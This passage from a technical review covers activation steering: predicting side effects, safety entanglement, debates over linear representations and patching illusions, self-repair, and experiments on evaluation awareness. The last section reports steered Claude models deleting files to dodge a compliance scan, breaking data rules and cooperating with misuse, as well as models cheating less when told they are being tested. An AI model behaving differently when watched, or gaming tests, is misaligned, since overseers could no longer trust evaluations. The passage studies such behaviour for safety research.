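The same researchers also built a method that predicts side effects from unsteered text. It has two parts. For each behaviour j, a linear probe rⱼ estimates the judge's score from activations at a later layer. A matrix W estimates those later activations from the activations at the layer where the steering would occur. If vᵢ is the steering vector for behaviour i, the predicted effect on behaviour j is

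Mᵢⱼ = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

Because the formula uses a steering vector for one behaviour and a probe for the other, it can predict asymmetric effects. Suppose W leaves vectors unchanged and the two behaviours have these vectors and probes:

| Behaviour | Steering vector | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.5, 1) |

Steering with vector A changes behaviour B by 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 = 0.5. Steering with vector B changes behaviour A by 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2. Each vector still increases the behaviour it targets, by 1 for A and 1.1 for B.

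For the 10% of effects that the formula predicted to be largest, it gave the right sign in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The size of an effect depended mainly on the behaviour affected, and some behaviours respond to almost any vector. Ranking behaviours by their average response to other vectors identified the largest effects more accurately than the formula did, although it requires earlier steering experiments.

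Fitting the probes and the matrix took 1,288 to 2,039 texts per model, compared with about 128,000 for the full map. Unlike the small test pushes described earlier, the method needs no steering. But its forecasts are rough: the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.79 to 0.91 between two halves of the measurements. These figures also exclude behaviours that the probes could not read reliably. Using the actual change in later activations instead of W's estimate helped only a little, so most of the error comes from the probes. The forecasts can suggest which behaviours to test first, but they cannot replace the tests.

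*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) predicts the overall loss rather than effects on particular behaviours. It defines collateral damage as the expected unintended shift of an activation along directions other than the target. In Qwen2.5-14B, the correlation between this quantity and accuracy across six tests was stronger than −0.9. Stronger pushes probably increase both the shift and the number of errors, which may account for part of the correlation. According to the paper, a push of a given length can do more harm in some directions than in others, whereas most steering methods treat all directions as equally harmful.

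### Effects on safety behaviour

Steering for a harmless trait can weaken a model's safeguards, even if the experimenter never meant to affect them. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, studied such effects with five steering methods and 18 datasets. They steered one aspect of a model's behaviour, such as hallucination or bias, and measured the change in all the others. If yⱼ is the score on dataset j before steering and yⱼ′ the score afterwards, their measure over n datasets is

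entanglement = √( [(y₁′ − y₁)² + … + (yₙ′ − yₙ)²] / n )

Squaring the changes prevents gains and losses from cancelling. For example, changes of +10, −10 and 0 points average to zero but give an entanglement of 8.2 points.

Reasoning scores changed little, with entanglement below 2% in every case. The largest changes were in moral and political judgement and in social behaviour, such as flattering the user. In these areas, entanglement exceeded 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and reached about 5% in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Testing only reasoning would have missed most of the side effects.

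The same intervention could also have opposite effects in different models. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. In Llama, steering it to stay faithful to a supplied text weakened its safeguards, made its answers more biased and worsened its moral judgements. These side effects occurred even when a gate applied the steering only to selected prompts.

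Two precautions generally reduced these effects. One was to reject any combination of layer and strength that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. The other was the gate, which usually kept the intended effect and caused less entanglement than unfiltered steering. The gate worked poorly for bias because the test questions resembled the ordinary prompts used to set it, so it opened too often.

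An unwanted behaviour can also seem to disappear because the model's text has become incoherent. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, found that steering with a vector derived from one narrow subject worsened a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, but that the measured effect shrank at high steering strengths as the text broke down. A low rate of harmful answers is therefore reassuring only if the answers are still coherent.

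### Training the safety cost away

In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment*, Li and Kasneci (2026) tested how much of this side effect could be avoided by correcting steering vectors for three traits, including self-awareness, after building them in the usual way. They trained the correction to restore the model's safeguards, provided that the vector kept its intended effect and the model did not start refusing harmless requests. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests in adversarial tests, and how much of the intended effect the corrected vectors kept on average.

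| Model | Unmodified | Original vectors | Corrected vectors | Intended effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 15.7% | 105% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 7.5% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 2.3% | 113% |

The correction removed most or all of the added risk and also worked on types of adversarial test not used in training. Refusals of ordinary requests hardly changed, but refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous rose by up to about 4 percentage points compared with the original vectors. For one trait in Llama, training without the limit on refusals raised refusals of harmless questions to 13 percentage points above the unmodified model's level.

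Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a steering vector is largely separable from the useful part. Their results support this, but the correction also seems to make models more cautious, since both Qwen models ended up safer than they were without any steering. This is possible because subtracting a component from a vector amounts to adding a second vector, which can have its own effect. The main tests covered only three traits, which Li and Kasneci chose because they were easy to steer.

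*STR* (2026) takes a related approach, training a replacement for part of the network's computation using examples of behaviour that should stay the same under steering. Both methods protect only the behaviour that their training covers. Raj's maths results show that an intervention can stay within its limits on the protected tests and still do damage elsewhere, so a fair test of either method must include abilities that its training left out.

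## What a successful intervention shows about the network

When a steering vector works, researchers often draw a conclusion about the network as well as its output. The reasoning usually has three steps:

1. Adding v to the activations produces behaviour B.
2. So v represents B.
3. So the network uses v when it shows B without any intervention.

Controlling the output requires only the first step, but explaining how the network works requires all three, and each can fail separately.

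### One direction, four tasks

The statement that adding v produces B leaves out how strongly v is added. Under the linear representation hypothesis this hardly matters, because adding a larger multiple of v should produce more of the same behaviour. Hewitt tested this assumption, which Chris Olah of Anthropic had called "intensity as scaling". Hewitt also tested a related assumption, "composition as addition", which holds that adding two vectors combines their effects.

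In the first of Hewitt's two experiments described earlier, one trained vector v has four strengths, α₁ to α₄, each for a different task, such as writing with negative sentiment. Adding αᵢv steers the network towards task i and not towards the other three. In the second experiment, v₁ and v₂ each steer towards their own task, but v₁ + v₂ steers towards an unrelated third task.

A few ReLU units are enough to produce the second effect. Suppose the later layers compute three scores from an activation (a₁, a₂):

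task 1: max(0, a₁ − a₂)

task 2: max(0, a₂ − a₁)

task 3: max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 1)

| Vector added to (0, 0) | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ = (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| v₂ = (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| v₁ + v₂ = (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The four strengths can each select a different task in a similar way. If s is the activation's component along v, the score max(0, 1 − |s − k|) is above zero only when s is within 1 of k, so when s is 1, 2, 3 or 4, only the score for that value is above zero. Three ReLU units can compute each score, and a language model has thousands of non-linear units in every layer.

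The earlier objection that trained vectors are less natural than mean differences applies here too. Hewitt replies that a definition of "natural" would have to exclude these counterexamples. Hewitt accepts that such a definition may exist and that some directions may be truly linear, but concludes that linearity is too unreliable to be the basis for interpretability and safety work.

According to Bhattarai and Alhanai, by contrast, experiments overwhelmingly support the hypothesis, although a direction computed from a limited set of examples may include other factors that occur alongside the concept. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes a case in which addition works as the hypothesis predicts. The researchers set a transformer's activation to weighted mixtures of the vectors for its training tasks and left the part of the activation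 at right angles to those vectors unchanged. The output followed the weights across the whole range of mixtures. If only the task with the largest weight had determined the output, a mixture of 60% and 40% would have given the first task's output.

Adding vectors computed from contrasting examples is less dependable. *ORBIT* (2026) reports that the lengths of such vectors vary considerably between traits and layers. The longest vector can therefore dominate the sum, and which vector is longest depends on the layer. Rescaling the vectors might solve this problem, so the problem is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than Hewitt's result. These findings suggest that some directions behave linearly over some range of strengths. Testing only one strength or one vector does not establish that range.

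### Writing a concept and reading it

Even if the hypothesis holds exactly, "v represents B" can mean either that the network adds v to its activations when B is present, or that later layers measure B by taking a dot product with v. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the vector added for a feature can be almost at right angles to the vector used to measure it, and that the vectors added for two different features can point in almost the same direction. Both can happen in only two dimensions.

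| Feature | Vector that writes it | Vector that reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 10) | (0.5, 0.05) |
| 2 | (−1, 10) | (−0.5, 0.05) |

Adding (1, 10) raises the reading of feature 1 by 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and leaves the reading of feature 2 unchanged, since −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. The intervention is perfectly specific, yet the two writing vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Each writing vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.2 with the vector that reads the same feature. Such cases do not arise if every vector has a length close to 1, but a trained network need not meet this condition.

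The behaviour can be ambiguous too. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four open-weight models with vectors from nine extraction methods. They applied each vector at the same strength while a model answered a questionnaire about its attitude to risk and while it performed a risk-taking task. The directions that changed the answers were largely separate from those that changed the actions. A vector that makes a model describe itself as a risk-taker is therefore weak evidence of a general direction for risk-taking.

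### Straight and curved paths between weekdays

Hewitt asks for a definition of "natural". One measurable option is to call an intervention natural if it keeps the activation close to those the network produces on ordinary inputs. Adding a vector can easily fail this test, because real activations may lie along a curve while the vector moves them in a straight line.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two kinds of path. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and recorded activations at layer 28 of 32. They then averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer, which gave one point for each day of the week. These seven points lie in order around a loop. The outputs also form a loop, because the model gives most of the probability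 to the correct day and most of the rest to the days next to it.

The researchers fitted a smooth curve, or *manifold*, through the seven points. They then moved the activation from one day's point to another's in 50 steps, either in a straight line (linear steering) or along the curve (manifold steering). On a perfect circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is 0.22 from the centre and 0.8 from the nearest weekday. The midpoint of the curved path stays on the circle, between Tuesday and Wednesday.

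Along the curve, the most probable answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. Near the middle of the line, unrelated words sometimes received more probability than any single day.

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They started from a smooth sequence of natural outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without constraining the search to follow the curve. The table shows how far the outputs strayed from natural ones along each path (lower is better) and how closely the activations from the reverse search matched the curve (1 is a perfect match).

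| Task | Unnatural output, straight path | Unnatural output, curved path | Match with the curve, straight path | Match with the curve, reverse search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

Distances along the activation curve also correlated with distances along the corresponding output curve, with coefficients of 0.89 to 0.999. For straight-line distances between activations, the coefficients were 0.36 to 0.89.

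The orderly change from day to day is partly built into the method. The curve passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so the output should pass through those days as long as each average produces its own day. The reverse search is better evidence because it starts from the outputs. However, it was limited to 32 of the 64 dimensions in which the curve had been fitted, and the match for ages was only moderate.

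The same contrast appeared in a small network that predicts video of a car in a valley. Halfway along the straight path, the predicted image showed a blurred car, which then jumped to its destination. Moving along the curve made the car travel smoothly up the hill.

Both paths from Monday to Thursday end at the same activation, so adding a vector that covers the whole distance will make the model answer "Thursday". But this does not show that the activation's component along the vector measures how close the answer is to Thursday. Whether it does is easy to check for ordered concepts such as days and positions. The study does not test concepts such as honesty or refusal, which have no obvious sequence of intermediate values.

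### A patch that works through an inactive path

Activation patching seems safer than adding a vector because the inserted values come from a real run. But researchers often patch only one direction instead of the whole activation. If a and b are the activations from two runs, patching a into b along a unit vector v gives

b + ((a − b) · v) v

The result has a's component along v and b's values in every other direction. No input may produce that combination.

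Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show what can go wrong with a network that copies its input. It has three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is *disconnected*. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is *dormant*. Only the third carries the input to the output.

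For x = 1 the hidden activation is (1, 0, 1), and for x = 5 it is (5, 0, 5). Patching the second run into the first along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds (2, 2, 0) and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced the stored input, even though v does not involve the third unit. The difference between the runs along v comes from the disconnected first unit, and the patch carries it into the dormant second unit, which changes the output.

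A steering vector can change the output without using the disconnected unit. Adding (0, 2, 0) to (1, 0, 1) also changes the output from 1 to 5, although the second unit is zero for every input. A direction can therefore steer the output perfectly even if it plays no part in the network's normal computation.

#### The effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John visit a store, and the text stops before naming the person John gives a bottle of milk to. The correct next word is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 seemed to contribute almost nothing.

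The researchers used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. They trained one direction in the neurons of the layer 8 MLP block and another in the residual stream just after it. They then removed the part of the MLP direction that the block's output matrix maps to zero, which cannot affect later components, and the part of the residual stream direction that does not affect the three main name-copying heads.

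The table shows the percentage of the correct name's average lead over the wrong name that each patch removed. At 100% the two names are tied on average, and above 100% the wrong name is ahead.

| What the patch replaces | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
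| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

In the residual stream, all three patches that include the connected part have similar effects. In the MLP block, the trained direction seems to work, but most of its effect disappears without the disconnected part, and replacing the whole activation slightly strengthens the correct answer. The three-unit network showed the same pattern. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so a direction that works is not evidence that training stored anything in the block.

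The same mechanism may explain why researchers can edit a fact at layers where it does not seem to be stored, as *Does Localization Inform Editing?* found. Makelov and colleagues show that a common method for editing facts, a rank-one change to an MLP block's output matrix, has about the same effect as intervening along one direction in the block's neuron activations. These interventions almost completely stopped working without the disconnected part. A successful edit can therefore create a new route to the desired answer instead of changing the stored fact.

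#### The rebuttal

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that ordinary activations usually extend partly into directions that later components ignore, so a faithful direction can have a disconnected part too. In their view, the results show how a network distributes information and do not justify dismissing a direction.

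To support this, they apply the test to the third unit of the toy network, which plainly carries the signal. The unit's direction is (0, 0, 1), and the part that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching with only that part raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so a faithful direction fails the test.

This calculation depends on leaving the shortened vector at its new length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1. The patch then gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 3.2 + 1.8 = 5, so the third unit passes. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes, because its connected part points the same way as the third unit's. The toy network has only one connected direction because it has only one output number, so the rescaled test cannot separate a faithful direction from a misleading one in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction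 is artificial here, since rotating the hidden layer would swap the roles of the directions.

The reply is stronger on the experiments. Patching along the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They also point out that measuring the change in one name's lead over the other can exaggerate small effects. If a model gives one of two names a probability of 50.5% and a patch lowers it to 50.25%, the patch has halved the lead without noticeably changing the model's behaviour. In the experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so training could simply find a direction that makes the model produce the second answer.

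Makelov and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They tested the name directions on new names and sentence templates, and they argue that removing half of the lead is a lot for one component when several contribute to the same decision. In the main case, both groups find a working direction in the residual stream and hardly any sign that the MLP block carries the information. Whatever the effect is called, a successful patch along a trained direction needs further checks. One simple check is to replace the whole component, which correctly signalled a problem in GPT-2.

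### Editing a value that the network then uses

A stronger test is to check how the network uses the edited value. Suppose a program stores the number 3 and someone changes it to 5. The program should then return 6 if the next instruction is to add 1, and 10 if the next instruction is to double the number. An edit that only forced the output to 6 would produce 6 in both cases.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) adapts this test to a language model. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Every state has a visible part, which depends only on which moves have occurred, and a hidden bit, which also depends on their order. They used two sets of rules, the mathematical groups Q₈ and D₈, which differ in how moves change the hidden bit.

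The intervention changed the layer 12 activation at the token where the model had just written the hidden bit, so that it represented the opposite bit. The written text stayed the same. The edit was computed from the difference between the average activations for the two states, restricted to a 16-dimensional space called the *register*. The known rules determine what the next hidden bit should be if the model works from the edited state.

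| Test | Q₈ | D₈ |
|---|---|---|
| Next bit follows the edited state | 80% | 91% |
| Same, with an edit in 16 random dimensions | about 2% | about 2% |
| Preference for the actual next move's result over another move's | 57 points | 68 points |
| Preference for the actual next move's result over a copied continuation | 59.5 points | 80.5 points |

In the third row, the researchers kept the edit but changed the upcoming move, and the prediction changed too, so the edit was not simply pushing the model towards one answer. For the last row, they inserted an activation from a real run in which the next bit had been different. The model usually computed the new move's result instead of reproducing what had followed in the other run. The main results held in a second model, Mistral-7B, where 93% to 94% of predictions followed the edited state.

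These tests support, at least for this register, all three steps of the original argument: the edit changes the output, the activation represents the state, and later layers use it to compute the next state. The evidence comes from a model trained to write every intermediate state, so it shows that such registers can exist, but not that they are common.

### Whether ordinary steering works the same way

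Shih and colleagues then tested *function vectors*. This form of steering averages the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts containing worked examples of a task. On new Q₈ problems, a function vector produced the intended next state in 64.3% of cases, not far below the register edit's 80%. But only 5.7% to 13.4% of its squared length lay inside the register, and its median cosine similarity with the register edit was 0.254.

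They conclude that the function vector does not directly write to the register, but their figures are compatible with more of a shared mechanism than this suggests. The function vector's push was 2.19 times as long as the register edit, and the cosine between them was 0.254, so the push's component along the edit was about 2.19 × 0.254 = 0.56 times the edit's length. The push may therefore contain more than half of the register edit. Removing this component and steering with the rest would show how much of the effect depends on it.

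Their other experiment used two everyday tasks, putting verbs into the past tense in Qwen and translating English into Spanish in Llama. For each test, they prepared one prompt with correct examples and another with the same examples but the answers shuffled. If the function vector recreates the state that the correct prompt produces, two other interventions on the shuffled prompt should also work. One copies in the last token's activation from the correct prompt at the chosen layer. The other adds the function vector, scaled to the distance between the two prompts' activations.

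The table shows each intervention's effect as a share of the effect of copying the correct activations at the chosen layer and all later layers.

| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correct activations, chosen layer and all later ones | 1 | 1 |
| Correct activation, chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at the natural distance | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

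In Qwen, the function vector at full strength was 77 times as long as the natural difference between the activations, and in Llama it was 26 times as long. The intervention therefore succeeded without reproducing the activation that the correct prompt causes at that layer.

The vector's direction mattered in different ways in the two models. In Llama, four other vectors of the same length had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. In Qwen, three vectors taken from real activations or from another task had effects between 0.612 and 0.665, slightly better than the function vector, while a random vector reached 0.175. If the only control had been a random vector, Qwen's function vector would have looked more specific than it is.

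A further test added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. The effect survived only when the subtraction came late in the network, where even unrelated vectors began to influence the answer. If adding the vector had quickly established a lasting representation of the task, the effect should have survived an earlier subtraction too.

The one-layer copy may have failed because layers 7 and 8 come early in both networks, before the last token has gathered much information about the task from the examples. Attention in later layers would then bring in information from the shuffled examples and overwrite the little that the copy had changed. Copying one activation can work when the site already holds the relevant information. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Key*, replaced a model's activation at the word "Germany" in "The capital of Germany is" with its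 own activation at "France". Across 12 models, this kind of swap produced the answer that matched the new subject in a median of 55% of cases.

Shih and colleagues showed that a vector can control a task without recreating the network's usual activation. The third step of the argument therefore needs its own evidence. They tested one task and one layer per model, which they chose because steering worked well there, so their results do not show that most steering vectors work this way.

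### Why a failed intervention proves little

A component can be important even if removing it has no effect, because later layers can make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this in *The Hydra Effect* when they studied how a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind recalls facts, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played.

They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The *direct effect* is how much the layer's own output adds to the most probable token's score, according to the logit lens. The *total effect* is how much that score changes when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts and let all later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because the replacement could also disrupt later layers that depend on the original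 output.

In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. Several later MLP blocks, which had been lowering the answer's score, also lowered it less. Such changes can hide a layer's importance because they offset part of the effect of replacing its output.

| Contribution to the answer's score | Intact network | Layer 18 replaced |
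|---|---|---|
| Attention layer 18 | 4 | 0 |
| Attention layer 20 | 1 | 3 |
| Later MLP blocks | −2 | −1 |
| Total | 3 | 2 |

Layer 18 contributes 4 points directly, but the score falls by only 1 after the intervention because of *self-repair*, in which a layer's contribution grows in response. In the redundancy found in Phi-4's sign errors, by contrast, many layers push towards the same answer from the start. Some networks learn such backups when trained with dropout, which randomly switches parts of the network off, but this model was trained without it.

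Layers also counteract one another when nobody intervenes. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma but not GPT-2 or Phi, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added (average cosine similarity of about −0.2). When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match. The next layer cancelled the contribution completely in some directions and reinforced it in others.

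They suggest this helps explain why steering often needs extreme strengths. If the next layer cancels 90% of a push, the push must be ten times as long to leave the same amount in the stream. The average correction is much weaker than that, so it cannot by itself explain vectors 77 times as long as the natural change. The explanation is more plausible for vectors in directions that the next layer cancels almost completely.

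A failed push or deletion can mean that the network doesn't use the direction, that it has other copies of the information, or that later layers compensated. To tell these apart, an experimenter can measure the direct contributions of later layers before and after the intervention. If some change to offset the intervention, repeating the test with those layers held at their original values will show whether the direction mattered. If none change and the output stays the same, the negative result is much stronger evidence that the network didn't use the direction on those inputs.

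## Interventions in safety tests, and models that notice them

Before releasing a model, developers test it in staged situations where it could do harm, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Good behaviour in these tests is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way in real use. A model shows *evaluation awareness* when it treats its situation as a test, and this awareness is *verbalised* if the model writes it down. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the low deception rates of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

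An experimenter can subtract a vector for "this is a test" from a model's activations. If the model then behaves worse, its good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model, describes such an experiment. The researchers chose 14 vectors that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four were differences between the model's activations on two short texts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional".

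The researchers steered the model away from each vector at every token position. They tuned the steering strength by hand to get the largest visible effect without much damage to the text, and excluded responses that a classifier marked as garbled. They used ten random autoencoder features as controls.

| Test | Unsteered: mentions a test | Unsteered: misaligned actions | Steered: misaligned actions | Older Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
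|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged temptations | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

In staged scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, suppressing any of the 14 vectors made it mention a test less often, but suppressing only some of them led to misaligned actions. Intervening on random features had a smaller effect on these mentions and led to no misaligned actions, so changing the activations does not by itself explain the result.

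However, the random features matched only the ten chosen features in length, so they are a weaker control for the four contrast vectors.

One of those contrast vectors, for "testing" as opposed to "conversation", changed the model's behaviour in a test where it plays an assistant at a company that has been leaking its techniques to students. A compliance scan is due, and a maintenance window would let the assistant delete the files without a record. The unsteered model refused to delete them and didn't mention a test, while the steered model did its routine work and then deleted them. This suggests that unverbalised awareness of the test had influenced the refusal. But the steered model wrote no reasoning about the deletion, as unsteered models usually do when they misbehave, and Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have impaired its reasoning.

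Longer conversations, or *audits*, in which another model plays the user and simulates the environment, provide evidence that the model doesn't misbehave simply because it is confused. With "fake or suspicious content" suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that training a model on private data marked "DO NOT USE" broke the rules, then decided to do it anyway. The strongest effects in these audits were clearly larger than those of random features. In most of these cases, the model went along with harmful instructions. No vector made it behave worse than Claude Sonnet 4.

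Anthropic also examined whether the features matter without an intervention, using 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model. Among the responses that did not mention a test, the features' natural activity predicted misalignment only slightly better than chance. The features therefore explain at most a small part of the ordinary variation in behaviour.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic repeated the experiment on later models, with mixed results. In Claude Opus 4.5, suppressing some of the vectors lowered scores on tests of deception and sycophancy, but suppressing others made the model more aligned, and random vectors sometimes changed the scores by as much. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness was unlikely to have a severe effect on those tests.

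For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used better control vectors, built in the same way as the others but from neutral pairs such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". The researchers steered at every layer with a strength of 0.1, meaning a tenth of the average length of an activation in the middle layer. They found that this was about the strongest push that kept garbled text negligible. But in a model with 50 layers, pushes of this size in one direction would add up to five times that average length if no layer cancelled any of them.

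| Model | Vectors suppressed | Effect in the audits | Little or no effect on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | Moderate increase in misaligned behaviour with one vector, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts | Blackmail, sabotage, deception and sycophancy tests |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 3 | Moderate increase with all three, mainly cooperation with misuse | Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation |

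Mythos Preview's average deception score rose slightly, but Anthropic found no transcript that scored above 4 out of 10, even with steering. Suppressing the same three vectors increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models.

Evaluation awareness has become more common. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 verbalised this awareness significantly more than earlier models, and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but found only modest effects on behaviour. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that 43% of audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. A score of 6 means that a judge model saw a link between the internal signs of awareness and a concrete choice. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect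 of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour. The objection is reasonable, because finding such a link does not show what the model would have done without the awareness.

Changing the prompt can provide evidence without any risk of damaging the activations. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a coding task saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This shows that what a model reads about being tested can change its behaviour considerably, but the result is tentative. It comes from one task, and the line may also have worked as a hint to behave well.

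### What a change in behaviour can mean

A model may behave worse under steering because it was hiding what it would do in real use, which is the most worrying explanation, or because of a side effect of the steering. A vector for "this looks fake" may also encode suspicion of the user, and suppressing it could make the model less able to recognise a scam or a harmful request.

Suppose a model refuses a request when the score m is above zero, where t is the strength of its internal sign of a test and s the strength of its suspicion:

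m = t + 3s − 2

| Situation | t | s | m | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in a test | 1 | 1 | 2 | Refuses |
| Same test, only t removed | 0 | 1 | 1 | Refuses |
| Same test, t and half of s removed | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Complies |
| Harmful request in real use | 0 | 1 | 1 | Refuses |

The third row looks like hidden behaviour, although the model would refuse the same request in real use. The increase in cooperation with misuse fits this explanation well. Anthropic suggests that Opus 4.6 may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a situation is a test. If so, the same process would also protect real users.

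A vector could also contain part of a direction for ethical behaviour, or steering could weaken the model's reasoning in general. Even if the vector is accurate, the model may not be deceiving anyone, because, as Anthropic points out, recognising a test could simply remind a model of its principles.

Researchers can check the method on models whose true behaviour is known. Hua, a safety researcher, and collaborators trained models to act differently when evaluated, so an experimenter can compare how the steered model behaves in a test with how the model behaves outside one. Anthropic took some of its prompts for Opus 4.6 from this work. Even if the method works on such models, it may not work when awareness of being tested arises in ordinary training.

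### Awareness that survives the push

A test in which steering changes nothing is also hard to interpret, because the model may still be aware that it is being tested. Anthropic examined Opus 4.6 with an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In a blackmail scenario, suppression by steering nearly eliminated verbalised awareness, but the oracle still detected signs of unverbalised awareness fairly often. The lack of blackmail under steering is therefore weak evidence about what Opus 4.6 would do if it treated the scenario as real.

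Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed another tool for the audit of Opus 4.6. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both built from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a written description z, and the reconstructor turns z back into an activation. Reinforcement learning trains them to minimise

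‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The description therefore has to contain information about the activation. It can still include false details, such as invented quotations, so the researchers rely more on themes that recur across tokens. In one case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

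*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* measured evaluation awareness by taking descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and counting the response as aware if any description mentioned a test. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never verbalised it. The rate was 26% on the coding problems of SWE-bench Verified. In ordinary coding sessions it was 4% (two of 50), and both of those sessions were about designing evaluations.

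These percentages are useful for comparisons but not as estimates of how often the model takes something for a test. If the tool wrongly flagged just 0.5% of tokens, and did so independently, 22% of responses would count as aware:

1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22

The tool can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model verbalised, probably because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long.

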